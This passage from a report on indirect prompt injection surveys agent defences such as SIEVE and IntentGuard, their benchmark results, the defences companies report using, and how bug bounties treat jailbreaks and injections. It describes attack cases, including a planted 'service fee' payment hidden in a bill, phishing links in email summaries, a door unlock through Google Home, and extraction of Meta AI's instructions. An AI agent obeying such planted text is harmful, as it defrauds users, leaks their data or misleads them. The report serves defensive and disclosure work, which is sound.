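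These designs lose usefulness mainly when the user's request leaves decisions to the text the AI reads. A program can't specify the steps in advance if the user says "do everything on my to-do list" and the list is on a web page. Such requests are also the most dangerous. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 43.3% when the user specified everything. Under the adapting attack, three input filters let through 46% to 54% of injections on the open-ended tasks. The planted text could look like another item on the list, so it didn't have to resemble an attack.

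Even a specific request can be hard to protect. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The bill contains the correct account, but also a planted demand for a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so a rule about tools or sources can't block the fee without also blocking the legitimate payment.

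SIEVE first uses ordinary code to compare each action with the expected steps and values. If the user asked the agent to send $50, the code can confirm the amount without using a model. If the code can't confirm the action, a second stage scores the action, based mostly on an LLM's judgement of whether the task requires it. SIEVE then approves the action, blocks it or asks the user.

In one benchmark, attacks against SIEVE succeeded 5.94% of the time, while the agent completed 97.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. In another, the figures were 0.34% and 87.63%. The results are impressive, but a simulated user with the relevant knowledge answered the confirmation requests, and real people may be less careful. The LLM in the second stage could also be fooled, and the researchers gave each adaptive attack only one attempt.

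Restricting actions does little against an injection that only changes what the assistant tells the user. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email summary that contains false information or a phishing link. To produce it, the assistant only has to read the emails and write a summary, which is what it was supposed to do.

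The IntentGuard defence makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow, then searches the context for the source of each one. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the software either warns the user or hides that text and reruns the model. Against one adaptive attack on a web agent, IntentGuard reduced the success rate from 100% to 8.5% on one model and from 72.6% to 10.9% on another. However, it depends on the model listing these instructions accurately, and a false statement in a message may not contain any instruction to find.

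### What the companies report using

| Company | To stop injections from influencing the model | To limit the harm if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Prompt Guard and other detection tools | The Rule of Two, including human approval |
| Google | Training Gemini on attacks, classifiers, prompt design | Cleaning web addresses, rules about combining tools |
| OpenAI | Training models to refuse | Link checks, confirmation, Lockdown Mode |
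| Slack | A content filter, changes to how it assembles the context | A filter on web addresses |

The Google row draws partly on daily.dev's summary of a post by Gavish. According to the summary, Google also turns newly discovered attacks into artificial training examples for its classifiers. The table lists the measures the companies say they use, but a company may not use every measure in every product.

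Public detail about xAI's defences is harder to find. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2025 xAI document as an example of testing with a fixed set of known attacks, a practice they also found in many others' work. Such a test can't show how well Grok would resist an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

Combining defences makes sense because each can stop attacks that another misses, but adding more of the same kind may not help much. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters, and Chu argues that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack that happens entirely within another. For example, a filter on incoming messages won't catch a false entry already in the assistant's memory. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that last across sessions, so there is little evidence of how well any defence handles them.

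### What bug bounties pay for

Coordinated disclosure works best when a researcher can reproduce a flaw every time and the company can confirm that it is fixed. A prompt injection may work only half the time, and a company may block one wording without blocking others. It can also be unclear whether two researchers have found the same flaw. These problems affect which findings companies will pay for.

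Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes the harm to other users hard to judge. Google normally pays the first person to report a flaw, and duplicate reports of jailbreaks are difficult to identify.

But Google does pay for some prompt injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives as examples an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. Particle News reports base rewards of up to $20,000 for flaws that cause harmful actions in Google's most important products, $15,000 for those that leak sensitive data and $5,000 for those that help with phishing. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000.

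The other companies' responses to reports give some idea of what they count as a vulnerability. Meta told the researcher who extracted Meta AI's instructions on WhatsApp that it doesn't pay for reports of bypassing a model's safeguards when generating content. Slack initially called the behaviour PromptArmor reported "intended". xAI closed all of Johann Rehberger's reports as informational, although some described ways to leak data. Google's published examples suggest that it would treat a demonstrated leak of another user's data as a security flaw.

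Excluding jailbreaks is reasonable for a programme that pays for reports of harm to other users. A model might produce a practically unlimited amount of forbidden content, and paying for each example could attract thousands of reports that differ only in wording. Companies can still study jailbreaks in other ways, such as competitions.

Researchers object when companies apply the same reasoning to problems that could hurt someone else. Willison, for example, objected to xAI's response to Rehberger. Excluding prompt injection from a bug bounty can also discourage reports. The person who tested Google Translate didn't tell Google because they believed its AI bug bounty excluded prompt injection.

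That description of Google's rules was too broad, because Google does reward some indirect injections. The tester still probably wouldn't have received a reward. The published Translate examples changed only what the person typing saw, and none leaked data or took an action, so they closely resemble the jailbreaks Google excludes.

Google's bug bounty seems to cover Translate itself. An early 2025 copy of the general rules includes nearly everything on google.com, where Translate runs, if the service handles reasonably sensitive user data. A web page that made Translate show every visitor a false translation would therefore have had a better chance of a reward, particularly if it helped with phishing, but nobody has demonstrated one.

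Google has a separate programme for misuse of features that work as designed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which may be inherent in a useful feature and need protections against large-scale misuse. A translator that sometimes follows instructions in the text could count as an abuse risk. Google has not publicly said how it would classify the Translate behaviour.
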